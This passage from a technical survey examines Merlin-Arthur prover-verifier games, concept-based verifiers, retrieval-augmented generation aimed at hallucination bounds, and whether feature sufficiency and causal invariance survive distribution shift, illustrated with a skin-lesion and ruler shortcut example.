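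They expect κ to cause little trouble in practice, because Merlin would have to find a group of selections like the fish during training, and the trick would also have to work on new data. They conjecture that finding such a group is computationally hard. That seems plausible, and the MNIST results are consistent with it, but two pairs of digits are weak evidence for more complex data.

An assumption about α is easier to justify, because a tester can give Morgana more computing time or more attempts than Merlin. With few features, Morgana can even try every selection. The original census data have 14 features, for example, and there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven of them. For larger inputs, using the same algorithm for both selectors doesn't guarantee equal success, as another constructed dataset shows:

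- Each image in class A has k nonzero pixels whose values add up to a fixed number s. Merlin passes these pixels, and Arthur checks the sum.
- Each image in class B contains the k pixels of a class A image, hidden among many others. Merlin passes any k + 1 nonzero pixels, and Arthur counts them.

Arthur is always right, although the pixels that Merlin passes for class A also occur in class B. To exploit this, Morgana would have to find k pixels that add up to s among many others, which is NP-hard. The soundness error may therefore be close to zero only because Morgana's task is much harder than Merlin's.

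Training settings can also make Morgana weaker. In the MNIST version where both selectors were neural networks, Morgana's learning rate was one hundredth of Merlin's. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that an auditor could use a separate Morgana to test a company's hiring classifier. The result would then depend on whether the auditor can run a search as powerful as the company's.

The theory also assumes that the input determines the class. The earlier example with a ruler and a lesion pattern violates this assumption, since even the full photograph leaves some doubt about the diagnosis. In addition, the theory covers only two classes.

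Sampling error weakens the guarantee further. With 1,000 test inputs and 95% confidence, each true error rate could be 4.7 percentage points higher than the measured one. This alone lowers the table's guarantee of 0.93 to 0.83.

### Earlier games and other adversaries

Wäldchen and colleagues credit Shiyu Chang, Yang Zhang, Mo Yu and Tommi Jaakkola with the first such game for interpretable classification, published in 2019. Each class has its own verifier, which only accepts or rejects evidence for that class. A helpful prover selects features from inputs in the class, and an adversarial prover selects them from inputs outside it. Chang's team showed that the provers do best by selecting features that have high mutual information with the class, and trained the game stably on large text datasets. But the theory assumes that features are independent and that a prover picks one feature without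 seeing the others. It also assumes optimal play, so it gives no numerical guarantee for imperfect networks.

Anil and colleagues introduced the name "prover-verifier games" in 2021 and studied when training settles into a state with no completeness or soundness errors. Their game has one prover, which argues for a randomly chosen class, so with ten classes it argues for the right one only a tenth of the time. Their analysis assumes that a perfect strategy exists and that training can reach it, but such a strategy may not exist when Merlin is allowed to pass only a few pixels. The Merlin-Arthur bound applies at any point in training, even before it settles, but it depends instead on κ and α.

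Other ways of adding an adversary don't avoid the problem of κ. Yu and colleagues (2019) give the features the selector leaves out to an adversarial classifier, which should not be able to recognize the class from them. This resembles the exclusion condition for tissue tiles. In the fish and fruit example, the adversary can recognize the class only in the two crowded pictures, so the selector can still use uninformative fish and fruits.

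In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, Arthur sees Merlin's and Morgana's selections together. Wäldchen and colleagues show how this can fail, using pairs of numbers as inputs. One class contains (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and so on, and the other contains (3, 2), (5, 4), (7, 6) and so on. Except at the ends of the lists, each number occurs once in each class, so no single number is informative.

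Merlin always sends the smaller number, and Arthur assumes the largest pair that fits. For (3, 4), Merlin sends the 3, which fits (3, 4) and (3, 2), and Arthur correctly chooses (3, 4). In a debate, Morgana can't prevent this, because sending the 4 would only show Arthur the full pair. In the Merlin-Arthur game, Arthur sees Morgana's 4 alone, so he chooses (5, 4) and names the wrong class.

### Concepts instead of pixels

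*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) extends the game to many classes and larger images. A fixed, pretrained network describes each image by concepts, such as "small metal sphere". Merlin and Morgana then select concepts instead of pixels, 12 or 32 per image depending on the dataset. The table shows how often Arthur names the right class from Merlin's selection, compared with the accuracy of an ordinary image network.

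| Dataset | Pixels selected | Concepts selected | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 (3 classes of artificial scenes) | 96.6% | 98.9% | 97.9% |
| CLEVR-Hans7 (7 classes of artificial scenes) | 97.6% | 97.9% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small photographs) | 15.3% | 83.3% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes of photographs) | 35.1% | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| COCOLogic (photographs sorted by logical rules) | 42.6% | 75.4% | 65.8% |

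The game works better with concepts, but on the photographs some of the improvement must come from CLIP, the model that supplies the concepts, which was trained on a huge collection of captioned images. A classifier that used similar concepts without the game scored 79.3% on CIFAR-100 and 69.0% on ImageNet.

Soundness was above 96% in every case, even where Arthur rarely recognized the class from pixels. These scores are less impressive than they seem, because Arthur would have perfect soundness if he always answered "don't know".

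*Neural Concept Verifier* proves no new theorem. It applies the existing one to each class separately, as a choice between that class and all others, which gives no guarantee for the final choice among all classes. On ImageNet, even the per-class guarantees would be uninformative for a typical class. With 1,000 equally common classes, a selection that carries no information about the class already has a precision of 0.998, because two random images almost always both belong to "all others". The bound can't exceed 1 − ε_c, whatever the values of κ and α, and Arthur recognizes only 67% of images on average, so the bound would be far below 0.998.

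Turan and colleagues treat the theory as motivation and don't calculate the bound in their experiments. They state that κ is at most the number of active concepts in an input. This seems too optimistic because the original limit counts possible selections, and there are 125,970 ways to select 12 concepts out of 20.

### Documents and language models

*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) applies the game to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model, here Arthur, answers a question using documents that a search system has found. Merlin and Morgana each hide 60% of the text, Merlin to preserve the correct answer and Morgana to produce a wrong one. They choose what to hide by removing one word or sentence at a time and measuring how Arthur's probabilities change. Training rewards Arthur for answering correctly when given the full text or Merlin's version,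 and for either answering correctly or declining to answer when given Morgana's.

The training made three small open models much harder to mislead on HotpotQA, a dataset without unanswerable questions. When a model answered a question correctly from the full text, it avoided a wrong answer on Morgana's version 90–92% of the time, compared with 35–51% before training and 24–28% after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on the full text was slightly higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. On another dataset, TriviaQA, soundness improved for one model but fell for the other two, in one case from 91% to 85%.

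Deiseroth and colleagues use the Merlin-Arthur formula to convert the two error rates into bits, assuming κ and α are about 1. They report that 0.29 to 0.62 bits of information provably come from the text. However, these values don't always match the error rates in the same table. For the smallest model before training, completeness of 98% and soundness of 89% on SQuAD would give 0.47 bits, but the table lists 0. After training, the error rates give 0.72 bits, but the table lists 0.62. The improvement from training may therefore be much smaller than the listed 0.62 bits.

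The theorem also may not apply. In the original theory, each input has a class, and precision depends on how many other inputs with the same selection share that class. Deiseroth and colleagues treat the correct answer as one class and all other answers as the other. But each question has its own correct answer, so there are no inputs of the opposite class that could contain Merlin's selection. They state that the guarantees carry over but don't prove a version of the theorem for this case. The error rates still measure how well the model resists this particular Morgana.

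Parcalabescu, in *Bounding Hallucinations*, a blog post about the same work, argues that approximate selectors only make the bound more conservative. This is true of Merlin, because a weak Merlin raises the completeness error, but a weak Morgana makes the bound too optimistic. If the measured soundness error is 0.02 and α is really 0.1, assuming α = 1 gives a guarantee of 0.93 when the correct value is 0.78. Parcalabescu also reports that the selections closely matched those of an exhaustive search, which is better evidence that Morgana is strong enough. Still, a search that removes one sentence at a time could miss sentences that mislead the model only when they are removed together.

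The blog post also uses a stricter definition of soundness, under which Arthur has to decline to answer when Morgana has removed the evidence. Under the paper's definition, a correct answer also counts as sound, even if it came from the model's earlier training rather than the document.

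## When does sufficiency survive a change of distribution?

Developers certify a set of features as sufficient on the inputs and data they have, then use the classifier on different ones. Whether the certificate still holds depends on whether it concerns the model's output or the label.

### Certificates about the model

Baseline and robust certificates apply to a fixed model and a fixed input, so a distribution shift can't make them false. But each new photograph needs its own certificate, and averages over many certificates can change because they depend on which photographs are included. Suppose the ruler alone is sufficient for 90% of the malignant predictions made by the earlier classifier, which needs only a ruler or an ink mark. At a clinic that marks lesions with ink and rarely uses rulers, that share may be close to zero.

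A probabilistic certificate can fail when the distribution of completions changes. Suppose 5% of completions change the prediction. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If the new distribution is within a distance of 0.1 of the old one, the probability that the prediction changes can therefore rise from 0.05 to at most 0.15. If we instead assume that no event becomes more than three times as likely, the limit is the same, 3 × 0.05 = 0.15. The two limits differ a lot when failures are rare. A failure rate of 0.001 could rise to 0.101 under the first assumption but only to 0.003 under the second.

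Either assumption has to hold for the completions of the given input, not just for the whole dataset. If the visible features have values that occur in 1% of photographs, a shift confined to those photographs moves the dataset's distribution by at most 0.01 but could raise the failure rate among them from 5% to 100%.

Shortcuts are a likely cause of such failures. In the earlier example, a suspicious lesion passed at δ = 0.25 because a model of the data added a ruler in 77% of completions. If rulers stop being associated with malignancy but still appear in half of all photographs, only 50% of completions contain one, and the failure rate rises from 23% to 50%.

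### Two shifts in the ruler example

Sufficiency for the label is a claim about a distribution, so it can change when the distribution does. Write P for the original distribution and Q for the new one. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) defines the two best-studied kinds of shift:

- Covariate shift changes how common the inputs are but not the label probabilities given the full input, so Q(Y | X) = P(Y | X).
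- Label shift changes how common the labels are but not what the inputs of each class look like, so Q(X | Y) = P(X | Y).

If neither equation holds, the relation between some feature and the label has itself changed. The term used here for this is conditional shift.

The table shows the chance of malignancy in the ruler example at three clinics. The first is the original clinic. At the second, half of the photographs still contain a ruler, but at random. At the third, only 10% of lesions are malignant, but malignant and benign lesions each look the same as before and get a ruler just as often.

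| What is known | Original clinic | Random rulers | 10% malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| suspicious lesion | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| ruler | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| ruler and suspicious lesion | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| ruler and harmless-looking lesion | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

With random rulers, the accuracy of the ruler-only classifier falls from 95% to 50%, while its model certificate for {R} stays true. An ideal classifier trained on both features at the original clinic also falls to 50%, because it learned to predict from the ruler whenever the two features disagree. A classifier that uses only the lesion pattern stays at 80%.

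This conditional shift is an example of sparse joint shift, which *Sparse Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (Tasche, 2023) analyzes. In a sparse joint shift, the label and a few features may shift together, but the other features keep their distribution given the label and those few. Here the ruler is the shifted feature, and the lesion pattern keeps its distribution given the label and the ruler. This is not covariate shift, because the chance of malignancy given both features changes, and it is not label shift, because malignant lesions now have a ruler less often. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) separates a change in how common the shifted feature is from a change in the label probabilities given that feature. Only the second change occurs here, because rulers are as common as before.

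The shift also makes {L} sufficient for the label, which it was not at the original clinic. The ruler therefore meets the definition of a spurious feature from *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, a feature that is informative in training but irrelevant in deployment once the core features are known.

The clinic with 10% malignancy is a case of label shift. The lesion pattern still agrees with the diagnosis 80% of the time in both classes, but a suspicious pattern now means a 31% chance of malignancy instead of 80%. The ruler-only classifier is still 95% accurate, yet nearly a third of the lesions it calls malignant are benign. The probability of disease that a doctor should infer from a feature can therefore change a lot even when the feature is distributed as before within each class.

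### A sufficient set under covariate shift

Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, proves that sufficiency is exactly what a set of features needs to survive every covariate shift within the original data's range. If S is sufficient for the label under P, it stays sufficient under Q, with the same label probabilities. The argument has three steps:

1. Sufficiency means that the label probabilities depend on the input only through the features in S. Write P(Y | X) = g(X_S).
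2. Covariate shift leaves the label probabilities given the full input unchanged, so Q(Y | X) = g(X_S).
3. Q(Y | X_S) is an average of Q(Y | X) over all inputs with the same values on S. Those inputs all have the same probabilities g(X_S), so the average is g(X_S) too, however common each input has become.

In the version of the example with a camera clock, the clock has nothing to do with the diagnosis, and {L, R} is sufficient for the label. If a new clinic photographs suspicious lesions only in the morning and nothing else changes, the clock becomes associated with malignancy, but it still adds no information about the label beyond what the lesion and the ruler provide.

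Conversely, if S is not sufficient, some covariate shift changes the label probabilities given S. Tasche proves this by building new distributions that keep only the inputs in some group. This is always a covariate shift because the group is chosen by features alone. For example, the set {R} is not sufficient, and keeping only the photographs with harmless-looking lesions lowers the probability of malignancy given a ruler from 0.95 to 0.83, although the probabilities given both features stay the same.

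An insufficient set can still survive some shifts. For example, if rulers become more common but the mix of lesions stays the same both among photographs with a ruler and among those without, the chance of malignancy given a ruler remains 0.95. A sufficient set survives all covariate shifts, including unforeseen ones.

Tasche corrects an earlier result by Johansson and colleagues, who had concluded that covariate shift carries over to a reduced input in general only if the reduction is reversible. Covariate shift also carries over if the reduction loses only information that is irrelevant to the label. But a classifier's yes-or-no output usually loses relevant information too. Suppose a clinic receives only suspicious lesions and uses the ruler-only classifier's output to estimate what share are malignant. It finds a ruler in 77% of the photographs. Using the original probabilities of malignancy,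 0.95 with a ruler and 0.05 without, it would estimate 74%, but the true share is 80%.

A minimal sufficient set may no longer be minimal after the distribution changes. If someone keeps only the photographs in the original data that show a ruler, {L, R} is still sufficient, but so is {L}, because the ruler no longer varies. The chance of malignancy given a suspicious lesion then rises from 0.80 to 0.99.

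The theorem applies only within the range of the original data, which matters a lot for shortcuts. Suppose every suspicious lesion in the original data has a ruler and no harmless-looking one does. Each feature then determines the other, so {R} and {L} are both sufficient for the label. At a clinic without rulers, suspicious lesions appear without one, a combination missing from the original data. P(Y | X) is undefined for that combination, so we can't tell from the original data which set to trust. Tasche suggests using the theorem as a test for fatal flaws, since a reduced input that fails within the original range is questionable outside it too.

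Sufficiency also helps when developers have the new inputs but not their labels. They can train on the original examples and give more weight to those that are common in the new data. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) shows that with a sufficient summary of the input, the weights need to reflect only changes in that summary's distribution. The upper bound on the excess error then shrinks at a rate of n^(−β/(2β + d)) instead of n^(−β/(2β + p)), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of examples, p the number of features, d the number of values in the summary, and β a measure of how smooth the functions to be learned are. With β = 2, p = 20 and d = 2, halving the bound takes 8 times as many examples with the summary and about 4,000 times as many without it. But the theory assumes that the summary is sufficient, and a learned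 one may not be. If it isn't, the same summary value can have different label probabilities in the two datasets, and weighting by the summary doesn't correct that.

### A sufficient set under other shifts

Label shift preserves sufficiency but changes the probabilities. For two classes, the new odds of malignancy given an input are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the new overall odds to the old overall odds. So if the old probabilities depended only on the features in S, the new ones do too. If the odds for a suspicious lesion were 4 to 1 and the overall odds fall from 1 to 1/9, the new odds for that lesion are 4/9, a probability of 0.31. A clinic that knows its rate of malignancy can correct the output this way without retraining.

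Tasche proves more generally that if each new label probability is the same increasing function of the old one, a sufficient set of features stays sufficient. The same function also converts the old label probabilities given that set into the new ones. Label shift with two classes is a special case.

Predictions from insufficient sets are also easier to correct under label shift than under covariate shift. When P(X | Y) stays the same, so does P(X_S | Y) for any subset S. The lesion pattern alone is insufficient at the original clinic, but the probabilities predicted from it can still be corrected with the same formula.

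Sufficiency can fail under conditional shift, however. Suppose staff at another clinic use rulers in the original way in the morning and at random in the afternoon. The camera clock now shows whether a ruler is informative, so {L, R} is no longer sufficient for the label.

### Bounds when the shift is limited

Even without knowing the kind of shift, one can bound its effect if it is small enough. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the Hellinger distance H, which for a finite number of outcomes is given by

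H² = ½ Σ (√p − √q)²,

where p and q are an outcome's old and new probabilities. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no outcomes. The method needs only the mean and variance of the model's loss on the original data, so it works for networks of any design, including ones trained on ImageNet.

For an error rate e and a shift of at most ρ, their bound simplifies to

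new error rate ≤ (√e · (1 − ρ²) + √(1 − e) · ρ√(2 − ρ²))²,

provided ρ is not too large. The same formula applies to the failure rate of a probabilistic certificate. A rate of 0.05 can rise to at most 0.13 if the completions shift by a Hellinger distance of 0.1.

When rulers become random, the joint distribution of labels and features shifts by a Hellinger distance of about 0.39. For the ruler-only classifier, the formula allows an error rate of up to 50%, which equals the true error rate. For the classifier that uses only the lesion, it allows up to 73%, although the true error rate stays at 20%. The distance measures how large the shift is but not which features it affects, so the bound can't account for a classifier ignoring the ruler. Weber and colleagues also derive versions of the bound for pure label shift and pure covariate shift.

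### The most predictive features may be unstable

Choosing features that stay reliable requires assumptions about which relations can change. Causal graphs, in which arrows point from causes to effects, are a common way to state these assumptions. A variable's parents are its direct causes, its children are its direct effects, and its descendants are its direct and indirect effects.

The Markov blanket of a label is a minimal set of features that is sufficient for the label. Under some conditions, it is unique and consists of the label's parents, its children and the other parents of its children, as Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2020) explain in *Model-Augmented Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Feature Selection*. No other set allows better predictions on the same distribution. But the blanket includes effects of the label, and people or equipment can change how those effects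 arise. In the ruler example, the diagnosis influences both the lesion's appearance and the use of a ruler, so the Markov blanket is {L, R}, and R becomes unreliable when a clinic changes when it uses rulers.

Dropping features can reduce this problem or make it worse. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, split a shift into two parts:

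I(X, Y; T) = I(X; T) + I(Y; T | X),

where T records whether an example comes from the original or the new data. The first part measures the change in the inputs, and the second the change in the label probabilities given the input. For the clinic with random rulers, if both clinics supply equally many photographs, the second part is about 0.15 bits given both features. It is zero given only the lesion and 0.21 bits given only the ruler. Throwing away information is therefore helpful only if it is the right information.

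Predicting from the label's parents is safer than predicting from its full Markov blanket. If the same mechanism always produces the label from its direct causes, P(Y | parents) stays the same even if the distribution of those causes shifts. This assumption fails if something changes the label's mechanism directly, or if a hidden cause affects both the label and its parents. When the label causes none of the features, the Markov blanket is just the parents. Yang and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a hard disk will fail from its earlier measurements. In medicine, the features are often symptoms, which the disease causes, so the blanket includes more than the parents.

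In the ruler example, the label has no parents among the features. The parents-only prediction is a 50% chance of malignancy for every patient, which is stable as long as malignancy stays equally common, but useless. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, analyze a less drastic choice called the stable blanket. It consists of

- the label's parents;
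- its children, except those whose mechanism can change and those that are descendants of such a child;
- the other parents of the children it keeps.

If only the use of rulers can change, the stable blanket is {L}, which gives 80% accuracy at both clinics.

Kühne and colleagues prove that the best predictor based on the stable blanket is never worse than the best one based on the parents under any permitted change. Their theory covers people who react to the classifier. For example, a driver who knows how an insurer sets its premiums might choose a different car color, which changes the prediction but not the risk of an accident, or add safety equipment, which changes both.

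They also show when predicting from the stable blanket gives the lowest possible worst-case error. Roughly, this requires that some permitted change can make the excluded features uninformative. Otherwise, the stable blanket may exclude features that are unstable but still reliable enough to use. In one example, a feature always equals a yes-or-no label under one condition and differs from it with probability p under another, and outsiders can influence which condition applies. The stable blanket excludes this feature and is empty, so the best prediction from it is 50% for every input, with an average squared error of 0.25. A predictor that uses the feature has an error of at most p(1 − p), or 0.09 for p = 0.1, whichever condition applies.

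### Testing for invariance across environments

The causal graph is usually unknown, but developers may have labeled data from several environments, such as clinics. A feature set is invariant if the label probabilities given its features are the same in every environment. Invariant Causal Prediction (ICP), which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced in 2016, uses this to look for causes:

1. Take each set of features and test whether it is invariant across the environments.
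2. Keep the sets that pass.
3. Return only the features that all these sets have in common.

If the mechanism that generates the label is the same everywhere, the label's parents form an invariant set, so any feature that belongs to every invariant set must be a parent.

ICP accepts two sets when applied to the original clinic and the one with random rulers. It accepts the empty set because the chance of malignancy is 0.50 at both clinics, and {L} because the chances for the two lesion patterns are 0.80 and 0.20 at both. It rejects {R} and {L, R}. The accepted sets have no feature in common, so ICP returns no features. This is correct, because neither feature is a cause, but it leaves out the useful set {L}. If the clinic with 10% malignancy is added, ICP rejects every set because the disease is less common there.

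*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) assumes that the label's probabilities given a feature set differ between at least two environments whenever the set contains a descendant of the label or lacks one of its parents. Under this assumption, it shows that the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all parents and no descendants, and that the set of parents is the only minimal one. Invariance alone therefore can't single out the parents, since adding any feature that isn't a descendant gives another invariant set.

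With the first two clinics, the first condition fails because {L} is invariant even though it contains a descendant. If a third clinic used a different camera that changed how lesions look in photographs, {L} would fail the test too. More varied environments therefore make it easier to identify causes, but they can also rule out symptoms that would have been reliable at the clinic where the classifier is used.

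Patel found that two natural ways of testing invariance rejected truly invariant sets in 49.3% and 100% of cases, instead of the intended 5%. A better test still rejected them somewhat too often. ICP's guarantee depends on the test accepting the set of parents, so such errors undermine it. Patel also cites a proof that no test of this kind can be valid for all distributions without further assumptions. With limited data, a set whose probabilities differ only slightly between environments is hard to distinguish from an invariant one.

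In an experiment by Kühne and colleagues, this kind of search corrected a mistaken causal graph. They used a physical device in which sensors measure a colored light source. Their first graph, based on the device's documentation, implied that only the light settings were safe to use. Statistical tests contradicted this graph, perhaps because background light affects all the sensors. A method that looked for sets both invariant and predictive in three training environments added two sensors to the light settings. It predicted with lower error than a model using the settings alone.

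### What the original data cannot reveal

A set that is invariant across the training environments may still change in the next one. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, illustrate this with a simplified model of skin cancer, in which the label is a number Y with two causes and two symptoms:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, X₃ = Y + noise, X₄ = Y + noise.

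The two causes and all noise terms have variance 1. In the new population, X₁ and X₂ each shift upward by t. X₃ also shifts upward by t, on top of any change caused by Y, while X₄ depends on Y as before. The sum X₁ + X₂ and the symptoms X₃ and X₄ are three equally noisy estimates of Y, so a model trained on all four features averages them. The shift in X₃ then moves the model's prediction by t/3, which adds t²/9 to the squared error. The table shows the average squared error in the new population.

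| Features used | Formula | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both causes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| both causes and X₄ | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| all four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| X₁ only | 2 + t² | 2.00 | 3.00 | 11.00 |

For shifts below about 1.2, the model with the unstable symptom is the best of the four. The last row shows what ICP does when the training environments differ only in X₁. Every set that contains X₁ is then invariant across them, so ICP returns {X₁}. X₁ is a true cause of Y, but the relation between them changes as soon as X₂ shifts. Because X₂ never shifted in training, no amount of training data would have revealed the problem.

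Federici and colleagues state a condition under which invariance carries over to new data. Whatever separates the training data from the new data must depend only on the recorded environment, apart from independent noise, and the label probabilities must be stable across all environments, including those absent from the training data. The training data can't confirm either requirement.

Under an unrestricted shift, unlabeled data from the new clinic can show how the features are distributed but not which inputs have which label. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves this for methods that output a set of possible labels. The same problem arises in the ruler example. If each of the four combinations of ruler and lesion pattern makes up 25% of a new clinic's photographs, at least three explanations fit these data perfectly.

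| What may have happened | Accuracy using only the ruler | Accuracy using only the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| rulers became random, lesions are as informative as before | 50% | 80% |
| covariate shift, each combination has its original chance of malignancy | 91% | 58% |
| lesion patterns became random, rulers are as informative as before | 95% | 50% |

Under covariate shift, the lesion-only classifier's accuracy falls from 80% to 58%, because {L} was not sufficient for the label at the original clinic. Using only the core feature is therefore unsafe under some shifts.

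To choose between the explanations, the clinic must either know how its staff use rulers or have some labeled photographs. Twenty photographs may be enough to tell the first explanation from the third. The ruler-only classifier would get at least 17 of them right about 98% of the time if its accuracy were 95%, but only about 0.1% of the time if its accuracy were 50%. Reliably telling 95% accuracy from 91% would take about 200 photographs.

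Kostin and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models that predict a number. Suppose developers have trained one model for each of two feature sets on plentiful original data, and the models' errors on the new data differ by a margin Δ. Reliably choosing the better model takes on the order of 1/Δ labeled examples from the new data, and no method can do with substantially fewer. Simply comparing the two models on those examples may take on the order of 1/Δ². In the skin-cancer model, the margin between using all four features and leaving out X₃ is 0.83 at t = 3 but only 0.06 at t = 1, so the small shift requires about 15 times as many labeled examples as the large one. A wrong choice also does less harm under the small shift, because the two models are almost equally good.

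The guarantee for their method doesn't require any of the feature sets to be invariant, which matters because invariant sets may be impossible to find. In their experiment predicting one gene's activity from nine other genes, none of the 512 possible sets of those nine passed the invariance test. They attribute this to the many unmeasured influences on the genes.

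## Do classifiers tied to chosen features hold up better under shift?

In the ruler example, a classifier that uses only the lesion pattern is 80% accurate both at the original clinic and at the clinic with random rulers. Ordinary training on the original clinic's data instead produces a classifier that uses the ruler, because doing so gives 95% accuracy there. Explanation-guided learning adds information about which features are relevant, so that the classifier learns to rely on them. If this worked perfectly, accuracy would fall by 15 percentage points at the original clinic and rise by 30 at the other. We should expect some loss of accuracy on data like the training data when a classifier stops using an informative shortcut.

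### Explanations can improve more than behavior

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, compared several versions of explanation-guided learning on pictures with known shortcuts. They pasted small pictures of clothing in ten classes onto CIFAR-10 photographs and added one of three cues:

- a colored square in the upper left corner
- a background whose own class goes with the class of the clothing
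- a color tint over the whole picture

In the training data, the cue matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the pictures. One test set kept this rate, and in the other the cue was random, so it matched 10% of the time.

They trained a convolutional network from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer. They added one of four terms, weighted by λ, to the usual training loss. All four terms are based on the outline of the clothing.

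| Term | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | the correct class when only the object is visible |
| Uncertainty | equal probabilities for all classes when the object is covered |
| Invariance | an importance map with little weight outside the object |
| Alignment | an importance map that matches the shape of the object |

Sufficiency and Uncertainty use altered training pictures. Invariance and Alignment instead act on an explanation, which is a map of how strongly the network's output reacts to a tiny change in each pixel.

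To measure plausibility, Dembinsky and colleagues calculated what share of the map's total weight was inside the object. To measure behavior, they used accuracy on the test set with random cues, and also showed the networks pictures with only the object or only the shortcut. A network that relies on the object should do well on the object-only pictures and poorly on the shortcut-only ones.

Invariance and Alignment raised plausibility, the share of weight inside the object, by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with random cues by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency improved plausibility less but raised this accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. It also most reliably shifted the classifier from the shortcut to the object, mainly for the colored square and for backgrounds that strongly predicted the class. Plausibility gains were smaller with explanation methods that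 hide parts of the picture and observe the output, which suggests that Invariance and Alignment changed the gradients more than the predictions.

None of the terms worked well against the tint. Cutting out the background removes a square in the corner but leaves the object tinted. When the training data had no shortcut, the terms didn't help notably. Where they helped most, accuracy often fell on the test set with the original cues.

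The reported gains are probably somewhat too high, because the team chose λ from five values by accuracy on the same test set with random cues. The test with only the object also favors Sufficiency, which trains on such pictures. Passing that test shows that the object is sufficient when an average background replaces the rest of the picture, but a network could pass it and still rely on a colored square when one is present. The results with random cues are therefore better evidence.

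A third measure, fidelity, tests whether a map correctly ranks the pixels that affect the network's current prediction. When the background matched the class in 95% of training pictures, Sufficiency increased accuracy under shift and reliance on the object, but fidelity fell for all six explanation methods. An ordinary network's map can have high fidelity because it highlights the shortcut, so fidelity doesn't show whether a network uses the right features.

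### Penalizing or randomizing marked features

Explanation-guided learning often starts from masks in which people mark the irrelevant features. The classic method, which Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced in 2017, adds the penalty

λ Σ ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x)‖²,

where m is 1 for irrelevant features and 0 for the others, and ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output. The penalty covers only tiny changes around the training examples. Suppose a feature R is 1 in photographs with a ruler and 0 in those without, and a classifier's score is flat near both values but rises steeply around 0.5. The gradient is zero at every training example, so there is no penalty, even if the classifier uses nothing but the ruler.

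Heo, Piratla and colleagues, in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), therefore train the network to give the correct answer when the marked features change by a larger amount. They minimize

loss(f(x), y) + α · max loss(f(x + ε ⊙ m), y),

where the maximum covers all changes ε of up to κ per feature. In the terms used here, this trains the network so that the unmarked features are sufficient in the robust form within that region. The exact maximum is too hard to compute, so the team tried random noise, an adversarial attack, and bounds on the network's output.

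Adding random noise to irrelevant features during training works poorly when a shortcut is spread over many of them. Heo and colleagues prove this for a linear model with D irrelevant features that each equal the label and one relevant feature that equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. After training with random noise, the irrelevant features have a combined weight of D/(D + K). With K = 10, this is 9% for one irrelevant feature but 91% for 100, because averaging many noisy copies of the label cancels the noise.

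The stronger versions also had difficulty with large shortcuts. In one dataset, half of each picture shows a handwritten digit and the other half shows a decoy that reveals the label during training but indicates a wrong digit at test time. Accuracy on the worst digit was 10.5% with ordinary training, 46.2% with the gradient penalty and 51.4% with the attack. Combining the two methods raised it to 95.8%.

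On ISIC images of skin lesions, the improvement came with a drawback. About half of the non-cancerous images contain a colorful patch, and the comparison includes no group of cancerous images with patches. The table shows the accuracy for each group.

| Training | Not cancer, no patch | Not cancer, patch | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 55.9% | 96.5% | 79.6% |
| gradient penalty | 67.1% | 99.0% | 63.2% |
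| attack | 65.4% | 99.0% | 71.7% |
| attack and penalty | 69.6% | 98.8% | 70.4% |

The combined method correctly classified more of the harmless lesions without a patch, but it missed more cancers. This is probably because a missing patch is a sign of cancer in these data, and a network that ignores patches loses that cue. The average over the two classes rose from 77.3% to 79.6% even though the method missed more cancers.

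The method also worked on photographs of healthy and diseased leaves, where accuracy on the worse class rose from 54.8% to as much as 80.1%. But the test replaced the background, the same part people had marked as irrelevant, with a single average color. Heo and colleagues acknowledge that any method that ignores the background can do well on this test. They had no photographs from outside the laboratory, so the result doesn't show how the classifier would perform in a field.

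Ghitu, Piratla and Wicker (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, return to the gradient penalty but apply it to a whole region around each training example:

loss(f(x), y) + λ · max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖,

where the maximum covers changes ξ of size less than ε. If the region around a photograph with a ruler includes R = 0.5, the penalty now detects the steep rise there. They approximate the maximum in three ways, again with random samples, an attack, or bounds. The table compares the worst-group accuracy, meaning the accuracy on the group where a classifier does worst. For the digits, they used the dataset from the 2017 study, whereas Heo and colleagues had built their own variant, so the digit scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

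| Training | Digits with a decoy | Skin lesions | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 22.4% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| gradient penalty at the examples only | 85.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| 2023 method with bounds and penalty | 88.1% | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| new penalty, random samples | 88.9% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
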